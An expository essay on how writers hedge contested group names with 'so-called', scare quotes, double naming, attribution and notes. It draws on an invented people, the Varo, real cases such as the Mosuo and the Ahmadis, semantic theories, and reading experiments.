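# Hedging a contested group name: "so-called", scare quotes, double names and attribution

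## The naming problem and the devices writers use

The name of a people, movement or organisation is contested when some readers take its use as acceptance of a disputed claim. Such a group usually has two names, a self-designation that it uses for itself and an external name that others, such as a state or an opponent, have given it. Using either name alone can look like taking a side. Hedging devices are wordings and punctuation marks that let a writer use a name without endorsing it. The common ones in English are "so-called", "self-styled" and similar terms, quotation marks, both names together, a phrase identifying who uses the name, and a note at the start of the text.

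An invented case makes the devices easier to compare, because no reader has a stake in it. A people call themselves Varo. The state they live in registers them as Eastern Tek, a branch of a larger people called the Tek. Some Varo politicians want self-government. A reporter is writing a short news item about police arresting twelve Varo men.

### Why a name becomes contested

Some names are descriptive, meaning that their ordinary words imply a claim about the group. The armed group that calls itself Islamic State claims by its name to be both Islamic and a state, and governments and many Muslims reject both claims. Other names imply a claim only to people who know the dispute behind them.

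The Naze of south-west China, about fifty thousand people on either side of the border between Yunnan and Sichuan, are a real counterpart to the Varo. In the 1950s the Chinese state classed them as a branch of the Naxi, a larger people to the west. Harrell, in *Ways of Being Ethnic in Southwest China*, describes two responses. In Sichuan many Naze claimed Mongol ancestry, and by 1982 those in Yanyuan County had won the right to register as Mongols in the census. In Yunnan they campaigned to be recognised as a separate nationality under the name Mosuo. By 1990 the province let them call themselves Mosuo *ren*, "Mosuo people", but the national government had not agreed to Mosuo *zu*, which would have made them the country's fifty-seventh official nationality.

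The naming dispute also involved territory. Some Naze wanted an autonomous county covering both sides of the provincial border. Others liked the idea of the county but did not want "Mosuo" in its title, because they thought it was a Han Chinese name that did not distinguish them from the Naxi. Calling people what they call themselves does not settle the question, because they disagree about who they are. One official told Harrell in 1993 that his people were Mosuo and had nothing to do with the Naxi, while another insisted in 1994 that they were Mongols. Writers also cannot always choose which name to use. The ethnologist Yan Ruxian published an early book on the group as the "Yongning Naxi" and explained in a later edition that she had not had permission to print "Mosuo".

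Names imposed from outside are common wherever a state keeps a list of groups. More than 400 groups claimed a separate identity in China's 1953 census, according to Weng's *Minzu Identity under the Nation-State Context, Ethnic Identity in the Local Discourse* (2014). The state now recognises 56, so most of the names people gave then have no official standing.

The dispute over the Ahmadis of Pakistan is about their religious standing. They regard themselves as Muslims, but Pakistan's constitution has declared them non-Muslim since 1974, and an Ahmadi who claims to be Muslim faces up to three years in prison, as the UK Home Office's *Country policy and information note* (2025) sets out. The penal code uses "Qadiani", an external name that Ahmadis consider derogatory. A writer therefore has to decide which name to use and whether to put "Muslim" after it. Amjad Mahmood Khan, a lawyer who testified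 to a United States commission on religious freedom in 2024, spoke of "Ahmadi Muslims", a description that Pakistani law rejects.

### What a name may seem to endorse

A reader may draw any of three conclusions about a writer from the name a news item uses for the Varo. The first is that the writer believes the Varo are a distinct group, not simply Tek who live in the east. The second is that the writer accepts the description in the name, which applies to "Eastern Tek" but not to "Varo", since "Varo" doesn't describe anything to an English reader. The third is that the writer thinks the group's political claim is just and, by printing "Varo", supports self-government. These views are independent of one another. A historian can be sure that the Varo are a separate people and still oppose self-government, and a civil servant can write "Eastern Tek" out of habit with no view about anyone's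 descent.

Philosophers have long doubted that using a name commits a speaker to the description inside it. John Stuart Mill held that a name, once given, is independent of the reason for giving it (quoted in Sider, *Kripke against Descriptivism*). Saul Kripke wrote that someone could, without contradicting himself, say that Dartmouth did not lie at the mouth of the Dart (quoted in Banno 2018, *Naming and Necessity reading group*). Kripke did allow that the name might suggest that location to some people. With a contested name, people fight over what the name suggests, and a Varo reader has every reason to notice the words in "Eastern Tek".

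All three conclusions came up over the adjective "Turkish" in the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Sagir and Others v. Greece* (2025). In December 2010 a group of women in Xanthi, in north-eastern Greece, applied to register a "Cultural Association of Turkish women". The Greek courts refused at first instance, on appeal and finally in the Court of Cassation in 2017. Their stated ground was that the description "Turkish" would mislead the public about the members, who had to be Greek citizens, and the appeal court held that the name broke a "principle of truth" that governs the names of legal entities. The refusal also involved the question of whether a Turkish minority exists. Greece recognises a Muslim minority, the one named in the 1923 Treaty of Lausanne, but no Turkish minority, and the judges in Strasbourg found that the Greek reasoning still revolved around that distinction.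 The political objection had appeared in earlier cases, where Greek courts treated similar associations as contrary to public order, but they did not argue it in this one.

The European Court of Human Rights ruled for the women and treated the three matters separately. It said that anyone unsure who the members were could read the association's charter, which admits adult women of Greek citizenship who live in the prefecture. It also said that even if the association's real purpose were to promote the idea of an ethnic minority in Greece, that alone would not threaten a democratic society. The Court did not decide whether a Turkish minority exists, and it did not need to, because it could protect the use of a name without endorsing everything the name implies. Careful writers have roughly the same aim when they use a contested name.

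Readers may not distinguish so well between a ruling on a group's registration and a ruling on who its people are. Eurac Research's *Western Thrace's Turkish minority wins in court* reports that after the registration judgment, the president of a federation of Western Thrace Turks declared in a press release that Greece could no longer deny his group's Turkish identity.

### The devices, on one sentence

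The reporter's item looks like this with each device in turn. The first two rows have no device and use one side's name.

| Device | The sentence |
|---|---|
| None, self-designation | Police arrested twelve Varo men. |
| None, external name | Police arrested twelve Eastern Tek men. |
| "So-called" | Police arrested twelve so-called Varo men. |
| "Self-styled" | Police arrested twelve self-styled Varo men. |
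| "Self-proclaimed" | Police arrested twelve self-proclaimed Varo men. |
| "Self-described" | Police arrested twelve self-described Varo men. |
| Scare quotes | Police arrested twelve "Varo" men. |
| Double naming | Police arrested twelve Varo/Eastern Tek men. |
| Attribution | Police arrested twelve men from a people who call themselves Varo and whom the state registers as Eastern Tek. |
| One-time note | *At the head of the article:* "Varo" here means the people whom the state registers as Eastern Tek. *Then:* Police arrested twelve Varo men. |

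"So-called" has two readings. On the name-informing reading, "so-called X" means "X is what this is called". On the distancing reading, it means "this is called X but is not really X". The Oxford Advanced Learner's Dictionary's *so-called* lists both, illustrating distance with a so-called "expert" and plain naming with a group of artists, the so-called "School of London". Dictionary.com's *so-called* puts the plain sense first, with "the so-called Southern bloc", and also reprints a Collins definition that combines both: named in this way, especially, in the speaker's opinion, incorrectly. Punctuation does not distinguish the readings, since the Oxford examples have quotation marks under both senses. A reader who knows that experts can be frauds will hear the doubt in "so-called expert", but one who has never heard of the Varo has much less to go on. Linguists have tried to explain how people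 choose between the readings.

The position of "so-called" also causes difficulty. "Twelve so-called Varo men" can cast doubt on the men, as if they were Tek passing themselves off as Varo. "Twelve men from the so-called Varo people" casts doubt on the group instead. Neither version shows whether the writer questions the group's existence, its name or its politics.

The adjectives "self-styled", "self-proclaimed" and "self-described" differ in tone, and dictionaries mostly agree on how. The Oxford Advanced Learner's Dictionary labels *self-styled* "disapproving" and defines it as taking a name or title, especially without the right to it. It labels *self-proclaimed* "often disapproving" and applies it to a title taken without other people's agreement. It gives *self-described* no such label, though the definition adds that the description may not be true. Merriam-Webster omits that reservation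 and defines *self-described* as "as described by oneself", with an anarchist as the example. The Britannica Dictionary labels *self-proclaimed* "usually disapproving", which is stronger than Oxford's label. It gives *self-styled* no label, but the definition refers the reader to "self-proclaimed" and so implies the same disapproval. On this evidence, "self-described" is the mildest of the three, and "self-styled" is a poor choice for a writer who wants a neutral word.

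All three adjectives also add the fact that the bearer did the naming. Garner, in *Garner's Usage Tip of the Day*, relies on this when correcting writers who use the French *soi-disant*, "self-proclaimed", to mean "so-called". One of them had applied it to the dialect in a song lyric, but a dialect cannot name itself. A reporter who writes "twelve self-described Varo men" asserts that these men described themselves as Varo, when perhaps all that anyone knows is what the police wrote down. Nor could anyone write "self-styled Eastern Tek", because the people did not choose that name. A newspaper that hedges with "self-" words will therefore hedge only the group's own name and not the state's name for it.

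Scare quotes are quotation marks that signal distance from a word rather than report someone's exact speech. The linguist Larry Trask, in the University of Sussex's *Scare Quotes* (1997), explained them as a way of disowning a term as someone else's. Sometimes they only mark distance, as in Trask's example of "inverted reconstruction", a linguists' name for a technique. Very often they also convey a sneer, as when an institute offers "self-awareness exercises", or when an army closes in on the "safe haven" of Goražde, a Bosnian town that the United Nations had declared safe but that was not. The Oxford Advanced Learner's Dictionary's *scare quotes* likewise explains that the writer usually disagrees with the use of the word. However, a reader may take the quotation marks in "Twelve 'Varo' men" to mean only that the reporter is quoting the police. Trask saw little use for scare quotes outside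 irony, and advised writers to use a word without them if they thought it appropriate and to find another if they did not. This advice works for slang, but not for a group whose every available name is disputed.

Double naming uses both rival names, joined by a slash, with one in brackets, or alternating through the text. Hatto Schmidt's article for Eurac Research uses "Xanthi (Turkish: İskeçe)" for the town where the women applied. Only alternation avoids putting one name first in every sentence, and brackets, more than a slash, make the second name look like a gloss on the first. Supporters of each name would therefore prefer different orders, "Varo (Eastern Tek)" or "Eastern Tek (Varo)". A reader new to the subject may also wonder whether a slash joins two names for one group or the names of two groups.

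Attribution means saying who uses a name or applies a label. In its note on Pakistan, the UK Home Office writes that the constitution "declares Ahmadis as non-Muslim" and that Ahmadis "self-identify as Muslim". Both statements are true whatever one thinks of the theology. But attribution covers only the terms it is applied to, and the same note refers without attribution to Ahmadi "mosques", a word that Pakistani law forbids Ahmadis to use for their places of worship.

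Attribution can also serve a hostile purpose. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported the arrest of 22 Ahmadis in the town of Daska for offering prayers, and repeated the wording of the penal code, which applies to members of the Qadiani group "who call themselves 'Ahmadis' or by any other name". This wording uses the derogatory external name without qualification and attributes only the group's own name. The reporter's opening uses "the Ahmadiyya community" and says they were praying in "their religious place", which avoids the word "mosque". Even-handed attribution has to cover both names, as it does in the table, which attributes one name to the state that registers it and the other to the people who call themselves by it.

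A one-time note states once what a name will refer to in a text, and the writer then uses the name unmarked. The Council of Europe attaches one to "Roma and Travellers". The footnote lists the groups that the phrase covers, from Sinti and Romanichals to Yenish, includes people who identify themselves as Gypsies, and ends by stating that it is an explanation and not a definition. That statement separates using a convenient term from ruling on who belongs. A note in the Varo article would serve the same purpose if the reader saw it. Someone who reads only the sentence about the arrests, in a search result or a quotation, sees "Varo" with no hedge.

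The choice among these devices depends on which readers will find the device neutral and on how much length or ambiguity it adds. A dictionary label is useful for showing how lexicographers judge a word, but it doesn't show how a Varo reader, a Tek official or someone unfamiliar with both groups would react. Some devices add only a word or a pair of quotation marks, while full attribution turns a five-word sentence into a long one. But a short device can leave readers unsure whether the men, the name or the whole people are in doubt.

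## What theories of meaning predict

Readers have to choose between the two readings of "so-called" each time they meet it. The most detailed explanation of how they choose concerns the German word *sogenannt*, which is built from the same parts. Härtl (2018), in *Name-informing and distancing sogenannt ‘so-called’*, argues that the word has one meaning, and that readers reach one reading or the other by working out why the writer used it at all.

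### How one word gets two readings

Härtl begins with the verb *nennen*, "to call". An act of calling involves an agent who does it, a bearer that gets the name, and the name itself. In the notation of formal semantics, "x calls y z" becomes:

∃e [CALL(e) & AGENT(x, e) & THEME(y, e) & NAME(z, y, e)]

This means that there is an event *e* of calling in which x is the agent, y (the "theme") bears the name, and z is that name. In *Man nennt das Sepsis*, "one calls this sepsis", separate words express the agent (*man*), the bearer (*das*) and the name (*Sepsis*).

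In "a so-called sepsis", the noun both refers to the illness that bears the name and provides the name, because *so* points to the word. The phrase amounts to "a sepsis called 'sepsis'". Härtl thinks quotation marks point to a word in the same way, an idea that goes back to the philosopher Donald Davidson. If so, adding them after "so-called" only repeats the pointing, which would explain why dictionaries print examples with quotation marks under both senses.

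"So-called" leaves out who does the calling, and the two readings differ over who that is. On the name-informing reading, people in general, or everyone in some community of speakers, normally use the word. For example, doctors call blood poisoning "sepsis", and the writer follows their usage. On the distancing reading, one or more particular people used the word on some occasion, and the writer disagrees with them. If a writer describes a shabby inn as a "so-called hotel", somebody called it a hotel, but the writer would not.

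Readers work out which sense of "so-called" is meant by considering relevance. Härtl relies on the linguist Laurence Horn's principle that speakers should say no more than they must. Telling people that blood poisoning is called "sepsis" can be useful because they may not know the word, but telling them that a hotel is called a "hotel" is pointless. Readers who assume that the writer had some reason for writing "so-called hotel" will therefore look for another one, most obviously that the building doesn't deserve the word. In a running joke in the British sitcom *Miranda*, the heroine's mother puts "what I call" in front of ordinary words such as "groom", as if nobody else used them.

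A familiar word makes the distancing reading of "so-called" more likely, but the rest of the sentence can override this. German yoga instructions mention "the so-called chair", an exercise for the legs, where "so-called" marks an unfamiliar sense of a familiar word. "So-called" can also express doubt about a rare word, as when a so-called "sepsis" turns out to be a harmless mosquito bite. Härtl leaves a few cases undecided, including one group name. In a report that "the so-called Alternative for Germany", a political party, has opened its convention in Essen, the speaker may be giving the party's name or doubting that it is an alternative. Härtl speculates that such vagueness may be the purpose.

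### From hotels to groups

Most of Härtl's examples are common nouns, so the predictions that follow for group names are inferences from the theory.

"So-called Islamic State" should sound like a denial. "Islamic" and "state" are everyday words, and most newspaper readers have known the full name for years, so they learn nothing from being told that people use it. They will look for another point and conclude that the group is not Islamic, or not a state, or neither, though the phrase does not show which. But someone who met the name in the first reports about the group could take "so-called" as an introduction, much as in the yoga instructions. If that is right, the phrase came to sound more hostile as the name became better known, even if the editors who printed it always meant the same thing by it.

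Unlike "so-called hotel", "so-called Varo" should simply introduce a new name to an outsider, since "Varo" contains no description that the people could fail to fit. However, Härtl defines familiarity relative to a community of speakers, and to a Varo reader the name is at least as ordinary as "hotel". She learns nothing from reading that her people are called Varo, so she has the same reason as the hotel guest to suspect a sneer. The hedge would then seem insulting to the people it describes but harmless to readers with no stake in the dispute.

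A Tek official might object to the same phrase for the opposite reason. On the name-informing reading, "so-called Varo" presents "Varo" as the usual name for these people, one the writer also uses. The state holds that their name is Eastern Tek. So the reading that seems neutral to an outsider still favours one side's name, and the other reading casts doubt on that name.

### Four accounts of scare quotes

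Scare quotes raise the same problem without even the word "called" to help. Philosophers and linguists disagree about what a writer who uses them is committed to. Their theories give different results for one sentence: *Police arrested twelve "Varo" men.*

In 2003, the philosopher Stefano Predelli proposed that a sentence with scare quotes expresses two propositions. The "message" is what the sentence would express without the quotation marks, and the "attachment" is an extra comment that the marks trigger and the context fills in. Gutzmann and Stei (2010), in *Quotation Marks and Kinds of Meaning*, explain this with Predelli's example of a "debate" that resulted in cracked heads and broken noses. The message is that the debate had these results, and the attachment is that it was really a brawl. In the reporter's sentence, the message is that police arrested twelve Varo men, and the attachment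 is a reservation. On his account, a writer who uses scare quotes to avoid commitment still asserts the whole of the unhedged sentence.

Gutzmann and Stei object that the two propositions can contradict each other. Someone who writes that Peter's bagels are "fresh" would be asserting both that they are fresh and that they are not, when plainly only the second is intended. The same problem would arise if a state newspaper that denies there are any Varo wrote *twelve "Varo" men*. Gutzmann and Stei conclude that quotation marks have no fixed extra meaning and that readers infer their effect from the situation. Their example is *Charles G. Taylor is "innocent"*, about Liberia's former dictator. The sentence is sarcastic in an essay on human rights, but it reports the word used by his defence association when it answers a question about what the association said. On the association's own poster,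 the marks add emphasis. Quotation marks around "Varo" could likewise express contempt in a state newspaper, report a suspect's answer in a police summary, and add emphasis on a banner at a Varo rally.

On McCullagh's (2017) account in *Scare-Quoting and Incorporation*, scare quotes commit the writer to much less. The reader interprets the enclosed words as if someone else had spoken them, using that person's vocabulary and taking any "I", "our" or "here" from that person's position, then returns to the writer's own for the rest of the sentence. McCullagh compares this to following a bilingual speaker who changes language in mid-sentence. The reporter's sentence is then true if police arrested twelve men to whom the word "Varo" applies as that other person uses it, and the writer doesn't assert that the word is right. The other person need not have said it, so long as readers can tell what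 sort of speaker the writer has in mind.

Readers infer from context whether a writer who puts a word in quotation marks also rejects it. McCullagh's example is a sentence by Noam Chomsky about the slave labour camps of the new "empire of liberty", meaning the early United States. The mention of the camps makes it obvious that Chomsky rejects the phrase. If the sentence had been about lush fields and forests, the quotation marks could have just acknowledged that the phrase was someone else's.

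McCullagh uses words such as "our" to argue against Predelli. A historian writes that the Russian general Denikin "ordered our armed forces to advance on Moscow". Without the quotation marks, the forces become the historian's own, so the message cannot be the sentence with the marks removed. Likewise, if a reporter wrote that marchers wanted self-government for "our Varo villages", removing the marks would make the villages the reporter's own. For group names, though, McCullagh's theory requires readers to be able to identify the other speaker, and in news items they often can't. In the example of the twelve "Varo" men, the quoted word may come from the police, the suspects or a political party, and nothing in the sentence shows which.

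A third account treats scare quotes as statements about which words people ought to use, a kind of meaning linguists call deontic. On this view, the reporter asserts that someone calls the men Varo and that, by some accepted norm, nobody should. The evidence comes from how people can reply. Suppose somebody asks "Did you see that guy?" and is told "'That guy' is the Emperor of Japan." It would be natural to answer "That's true, I shouldn't say so", or to protest "Don't tell me how to speak!" Both answers respond to a claim about how to speak, though the other person never stated one.

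The norm behind scare quotes can be about truth, politeness or anything else, but the reader has to be able to identify it. It makes sense to complain that the "president" disregards the constitution, because people expect presidents to respect it. The same complaint about "Smith" doesn't work, because nobody expects anything in particular of people called Smith. Scare quotes around "Varo" should therefore puzzle a foreign reader who knows of no rule about who counts as Varo. A Tek official, who knows such a rule from the state register, would assume the writer was using the quotes to enforce it.

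The deontic account fits hostile quotation marks well, but many others express no reproach. McCullagh cites an American book that describes a company's plan to turn a bacterium into "a chassis for iso-octane", a technical expression the author borrows without complaint. A defender of the deontic account can classify this as plain quotation of someone's wording and keep the term "scare quotes" for disapproval. But De Brabanter (2005), in *On an alleged distinction between Mixed Quotation and Scare Quoting*, argues that there is no clear boundary between the two. One of the paper's examples is *Several 'groupies' followed the band on their tour*. The writer may dislike the word, think it unsuitable for these fans, or regard it as the slang of people whose speech the writer disapproves of, and readers can't tell which from the sentence alone.

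Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Covert mixed quotation*, studies mixed quotation, in which a writer uses a word and quotes it at the same time. The theory extends easily to scare quotes, though it is not about them as such. A word in mixed quotation has the meaning the quoted speaker gives it, and the sentence also conveys, in the background, that this speaker used the word. The speaker can be a type of person, as in the remark that young writers often make "noticable" mistakes, and can even be imaginary. On this theory, the reporter commits to two claims: that the men are what certain speakers mean by "Varo", and that those speakers use the word. The second claim is not part of McCullagh's account.

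Kirk-Giannini also argues that mixed quotation can occur without any marks. In one example, a speaker reports that their father screamed that he would never allow a marriage to a certain German, and repeats the slur he used for that person. Listeners blame the father for the slur, although the speaker put no audible quotation marks around it. On this account, quoting a word conveys what it refers to but not the attitude it expresses. This is useful for contested group names, because a writer could quote "Qadiani" from the Pakistani penal code and readers would know which people the code is about without attributing its contempt to the writer.

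The difference between these theories would matter if a Varo reader complained that the newspaper had denied her people's existence. If McCullagh is right, the editor can answer that the newspaper was only using someone else's word and that the reader inferred the denial. If the deontic account is right, disapproval of the word was part of what the newspaper asserted. Ordinary examples, from "chassis" to "empire of liberty", favour McCullagh, because writers use the same marks with and without disapproval. The complaint may still be reasonable, because an editor can foresee an inference that most readers will draw.

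### What the doubt is about

Even if a reader takes "twelve so-called Varo men" as distancing, the reader still can't tell what the writer doubts. A further sentence could settle this in at least three ways.

| What the writer doubts | A continuation that would settle it |
|---|---|
| The name | The proper name of their people is Eastern Tek. |
| The group | There is no Varo people, only Tek who live in the east. |
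| These men's membership | They were Tek from the capital who had borrowed the name. |

Härtl's analysis of "call" helps explain how this happens. If *so* refers to "Varo men", the bearers of the name are the twelve suspects, and the doubt is about whether they are Varo. If it refers to "Varo" alone, the bearer is the whole people. When a people's separate existence is disputed, rejecting their name can mean either that another name would be better or that there is no separate people to name. Rejecting the word "hotel" for a shabby inn, by contrast, doesn't call the building's existence into question.

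The danger is greater for names like "Varo" than for names like "Islamic State". Few readers of "so-called Islamic State" will suppose that the armed group doesn't exist, because they can instead doubt that it is Islamic or a state. "Varo" contains no such description, so a reader who senses doubt can apply it only to the name, the people or the suspects. Many editors know "so-called" from reports about Islamic State, but it may do more damage when they use it for a small people with an unfamiliar name.

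Scare quotes have all these ambiguities and add another, since the writer may only be reporting someone's word. A few added words can also change whose words readers think are being quoted. De Brabanter observes that in *Alice said that life "is difficult to understand"*, readers take the quoted words to be Alice's. If the sentence continues "to use Rupert's favourite expression", readers attribute them to Rupert instead.

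Attribution in a full clause avoids the problem by stating what "so-called" leaves out. The phrase "a people who call themselves Varo and whom the state registers as Eastern Tek" identifies who uses each name and makes clear that both names refer to the same people. McCullagh's test shows how scare quotes differ from such a clause. After "Someone that some people called a 'murderer' moved into a Harlem townhouse", one can continue "They didn't say that to his face", and "they" refers to the people who used the word. If the first sentence has only "a 'murderer'" as its subject, "they" has nobody to refer to. The full clause mentions the people who use the word, so a reader can ask who they are and whether they are right.

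A writer who attributes the name still has to choose a noun for its bearers. "A people who call themselves Varo" commits the writer to the claim that they are a people, which the state disputes. "Twelve men who call themselves Varo" avoids that claim but, like "self-described", commits the writer to a claim about what the suspects call themselves. "Twelve men whom police described as Varo" commits the writer only to a claim about what the police said. Attribution lets the writer choose which claim to make and lets readers see what it is, but the writer is still committed to that claim.

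### Whether an unmarked name endorses anything

Writers would need none of these devices if using a name plainly committed them to nothing. Whether it commits them to anything depends partly on whether the name is descriptive, like "Islamic State", or opaque, as "Varo" is to a reader who finds no meaning in it. The same name can be descriptive in one language and opaque in another.

The case that using a name doesn't endorse what it says is strongest for descriptive names. By Kripke's reasoning about Dartmouth, a journalist who writes that the Alternative for Germany held a convention hasn't agreed that the party is an alternative to anything. Härtl notes that capital letters can also mark a phrase as a name, as when German astronomers write *Roter Zwerg*, "Red Dwarf", for a kind of star. Capitals similarly help English readers tell "Islamic State", the name of an organisation, from "an Islamic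 state", which is a description.

This argument shows that the writer has not asserted the description, but the writer may still have conveyed something by using the name. Slurs are the clearest example, since people may agree about whom a slur refers to and still hold its user responsible for the contempt. Kirk-Giannini points out that a speaker who uses a slur in a question usually still expresses contempt, even though the speaker asserts nothing. A derogatory name given by outsiders may work the same way. "Qadiani" describes nothing to most English readers, but an Ahmadi who sees it used without a hedge has reason to think the writer shares the attitude behind it.

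A speaker who uses a name plainly can also be taking a position on the name itself. Kirk-Giannini discusses two people who agree on everything the racehorse Secretariat did but disagree about whether he is an athlete. Their dispute is about whether "athlete" is a suitable word for a horse, and the person who says "Secretariat is an athlete" is claiming that it is. If this is right, someone who says "The twelve men are Varo" in the middle of a naming dispute could be claiming that "Varo" is the proper word for them. This would apply to opaque names as much as to descriptive ones, because the claim is about whether the word is suitable, not about any description it contains.

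But Kirk-Giannini adds that listeners prefer the simplest interpretation and look for hidden quotation only when they have a special reason. A reader who has spent years arguing over the name has an obvious reason, which a foreign reader of a short crime report lacks, and so may hear a claim the reporter did not intend. The reporter's other choices can also give readers a reason. Härtl adopts the principle that an unusual form of expression signals an unusual meaning, and by the same logic a plain form signals that everything is normal. If a newspaper always prints "Varo" in quotation marks and "Eastern Tek" without them, its readers can infer that it regards the state's name as the ordinary one. They could not infer this if the newspaper printed both names without quotation marks.

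## What experiments show about readers

A newspaper criticized for writing "so-called Varo" can reply that it only meant that people call them that. Härtl and Seeliger (2019), in *Is a so-called “beach” a beach?*, ran two studies that show how such a reply might sound. Their participants were German-speaking students, and the disputed words were ordinary nouns such as "bush". Other researchers have timed people as they read ironic sentences, or asked them how offensive it is to repeat somebody else's slur. None of these experiments tested "so-called" before the name of a real people or movement, and none tested double naming or a one-time note, so applying their results to a contested group name is always an extrapolation.

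Härtl and Seeliger assume that "so-called" conveys three things when speakers use it to distance themselves from a term. If a tourist complains that the so-called "beach" was a strip of volcanic grit, we learn that somebody has called the place a beach, that it isn't really one, and that the tourist thinks poorly of it. The two studies measured how easily a speaker can take back each of these meanings and how easily a listener can challenge it.

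### Taking back the doubt in "so-called"

In the first study, 66 first-year students at the University of Kassel read short dialogues. In one, a speaker mentions ordering an expensive plant and adds that "the so-called bush" arrived yesterday. The other person asks "Wait a second, do you mean that it's not a real bush?" and the speaker protests "I didn't say that at all!" In other versions, the other person asks whether the speaker dislikes the bush, or whether someone called the plant a bush. The students rated how coherent the protest was, from 1 to 5.

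Two further kinds of dialogue served as reference points for the ratings. In one, a speaker who has just said that the cat died of heart failure can hardly deny having said that it is no longer alive. In the other, a speaker who mentions that Max has brought her flatmate flowers for the third time can fairly deny having said that Max is in love. Härtl and Seeliger excluded four students who had rated the practice items the wrong way round from the analysis.

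| What the speaker denies having said | Mean coherence of the denial (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Something that strictly follows from the sentence (the cat is dead) | 1.53 |
| Someone has called the plant a bush | 2.25 |
| It isn't a real bush | 2.45 |
| The speaker dislikes it | 2.73 |
| Something the speaker only hinted at (Max is in love) | 3.59 |

All three denials about "so-called" scored below the middle of the scale. They differed by small but statistically significant amounts, less than a third of a point from one to the next. Denying "it isn't a real bush" scored slightly closer to denying that the cat is dead than to denying that Max is in love. These students evidently thought that a person who says "so-called bush" has more or less said that it isn't a bush.

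That counts against the editor who says "I only meant that it's called that". The editor admits the earlier use of the name, which is the part speakers find hardest to deny, but denies criticising either the name or the thing named. The students judged only one denial at a time, and a speaker who denies one criticism can still be making the other. In Härtl and Seeliger's examples, a guest at "the so-called hotel" can say that he likes the place but that it's really a bed and breakfast, or that it's a real hotel but a terrible one. The study has no rating for denying both criticisms at once, as the editor wants to do with the Varo.

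Every participant knew the word "bush", but "Varo" is new to most newspaper readers, and on Härtl's theory an unfamiliar name makes the name-informing reading more likely. This favours the editor, though the study can't show how much it helps, because it had no dialogues with unfamiliar names. The protest was also a flat denial, whereas an editor would normally give an explanation. Since the second speaker always raised the suspicion aloud, the ratings don't show how many people would have thought of it by themselves.

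### Challenging it

The second study, with 55 other students from the same department, tested how listeners object to "so-called". A speaker says that the neighbours bought a plant last week and that the so-called bush has already arrived. The students rated their preference between two objections on a scale from 1, a clear preference for "That's false, that's a real bush", to 5, a clear preference for "Wait a second, that's a real bush".

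Linguists find out what a sentence is mainly about by looking at how people object to it. People say "that's not true" to the main claim, but need something like "wait a minute" to object to a side remark. When the speaker's main claim was that the new tenant is a musician, responses averaged 2.29, on the "that's not true" side. When the speaker mentioned it in passing ("the new tenant, a musician, is from Hamburg"), the average rose to 3.09. The three parts of the meaning of "so-called" were even harder to challenge directly, averaging 3.40 for "It isn't a real bush", 3.63 for the earlier use of the name, and 3.83 for the speaker's dislike.

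Suppose a Varo reader objects to the sentence "Police arrested twelve so-called Varo men." If she writes to the newspaper "That's not true", she seems to be denying the arrests. To object to "so-called", she has to change the subject from the arrests to a word that the article used only in passing. Together with the first study, this means that the writer can't easily take back the doubt "so-called" expresses, and the reader can't easily contest it.

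Härtl and Seeliger suggest that a remark in apposition is easier to contest than "so-called", partly because it contains a word the listener can reject. Someone who hears "a musician" can answer "No, he's an actor", but "so-called" gives the listener no such word. By that reasoning, critics could more easily contest "twelve men, members of a people who call themselves Varo" than "twelve so-called Varo men". A Tek official could reply "They're not a people", and a Varo reader could reply "We *are* Varo, we don't just call ourselves that".

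The preferences were mild, though. Even the highest average was closer to 4 than to 5, on a scale where 3 meant no preference. The participants were also choosing between two ready-made replies about shrubs, whereas people who feel insulted by a newspaper may not care whether "that's not true" is the idiomatic way to begin a reply.

### The same words as information and as a sneer

Attributing a name in a full clause, as in "he calls himself a wine connoisseur", can also be a sneer, although it looks safer than "so-called" because it makes clear who uses the name. Raue (2023), in *Scare quotes in name-informing constructions*, used German sentences of this type in an experiment, including "Someone like that calls himself a wine connoisseur." Some participants read this sentence after one about a wine cellar owner who explains the peculiarities of different wines, and others read it after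 one about a colleague who served corked wine.

Despite the title, the test sentences contained no quotation marks. Raue printed the sentences in italics to show that somebody was speaking, and thought that quotation marks as well might confuse people. Thirty-eight students at Kassel read each sentence in pieces, pressing a key to see the next one, while a computer recorded how long they spent on the noun.

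Readers spent 971 milliseconds on the noun in the ironic stories and 963 in the literal ones, a difference well within what chance would produce (p = .71). The measurements therefore don't support Raue's claim, in the abstract and conclusion, that ironic uses are slower to read, which Raue counts in favour of theories on which people work out the literal meaning first. Reading times for common and rare nouns didn't differ reliably either (p = .12), although in the theory behind the study a word's familiarity plays an important part in producing irony. The only clear difference was that readers spent longer on compound nouns (1,056 milliseconds) than on simple ones (881), which Raue attributes mainly to the extra syllables.

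So the experiment gives no reason to think that a sneering "calls himself" slows readers down. It also didn't measure how many of them noticed the sneer. Two student assistants had checked beforehand that the stories made the intended meaning clear, but participants answered questions about the plot (whether Kim had met her mother, for example), not the speaker's attitude.

The design of Raue's items is more useful here than the timings. One sentence could serve either purpose, depending on the story before it. That should also be true of "twelve men who call themselves Varo", which should read as plain information after a paragraph on the history of the Varo language but as an accusation after one on forged identity papers.

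### What quotation marks do to reading

Another experiment did vary the quotation marks. Thirty-six native speakers of English read two-sentence stories, each followed by a test sentence. In one story, a woman wins thirty million dollars in a lottery and gives ten million to cancer research. In the ironic version, she gives sixteen cents. The test sentence, which expresses the hope that "the generous lady" will spend the rest on her own dreams, appeared with or without quotation marks around "generous". The third version was an unrelated story about a mouse that had damaged the Prime Minister's car.

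The computer timed the phrase containing the adjective and then the rest of the sentence. The table gives typical times in milliseconds, converted from the logarithms that the statistical analysis used.

| Story and punctuation | "the generous lady" | Rest of the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Literal, no quotation marks | 833 | 1,686 |
| Literal, quotation marks | 1,008 | 1,815 |
| Ironic, no quotation marks | 875 | 1,876 |
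| Ironic, quotation marks | 1,048 | 1,718 |
| Unrelated, no quotation marks | 886 | 1,333 |
| Unrelated, quotation marks | 996 | 1,332 |

Quotation marks at first slowed readers by 12 to 21 per cent, whether the story was ironic or literal. In the ironic stories, readers then finished the rest of the sentence about 8 per cent faster if they had seen quotation marks (p = .045). In the literal stories they were about 8 per cent slower, but this difference could be due to chance after correcting for the number of comparisons (p = .15).

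In the total of the two columns, the marks saved no time, even where they suited the story. An ironic sentence took about 2.8 seconds with or without the marks, and a literal one went from about 2.5 seconds without them to 2.8 with them.

Afterwards, participants rated how well the sentence fitted the story. Quotation marks improved the fit of ironic sentences and worsened the fit of literal ones. They also increased the time people needed to decide about literal sentences, from about 1.9 seconds to 2.4. The average rating of literal sentences with quotation marks still stayed in the better half of the scale. But participants had apparently expected the marks to have a purpose, and a woman who gives away ten million dollars is generous in the literal sense.

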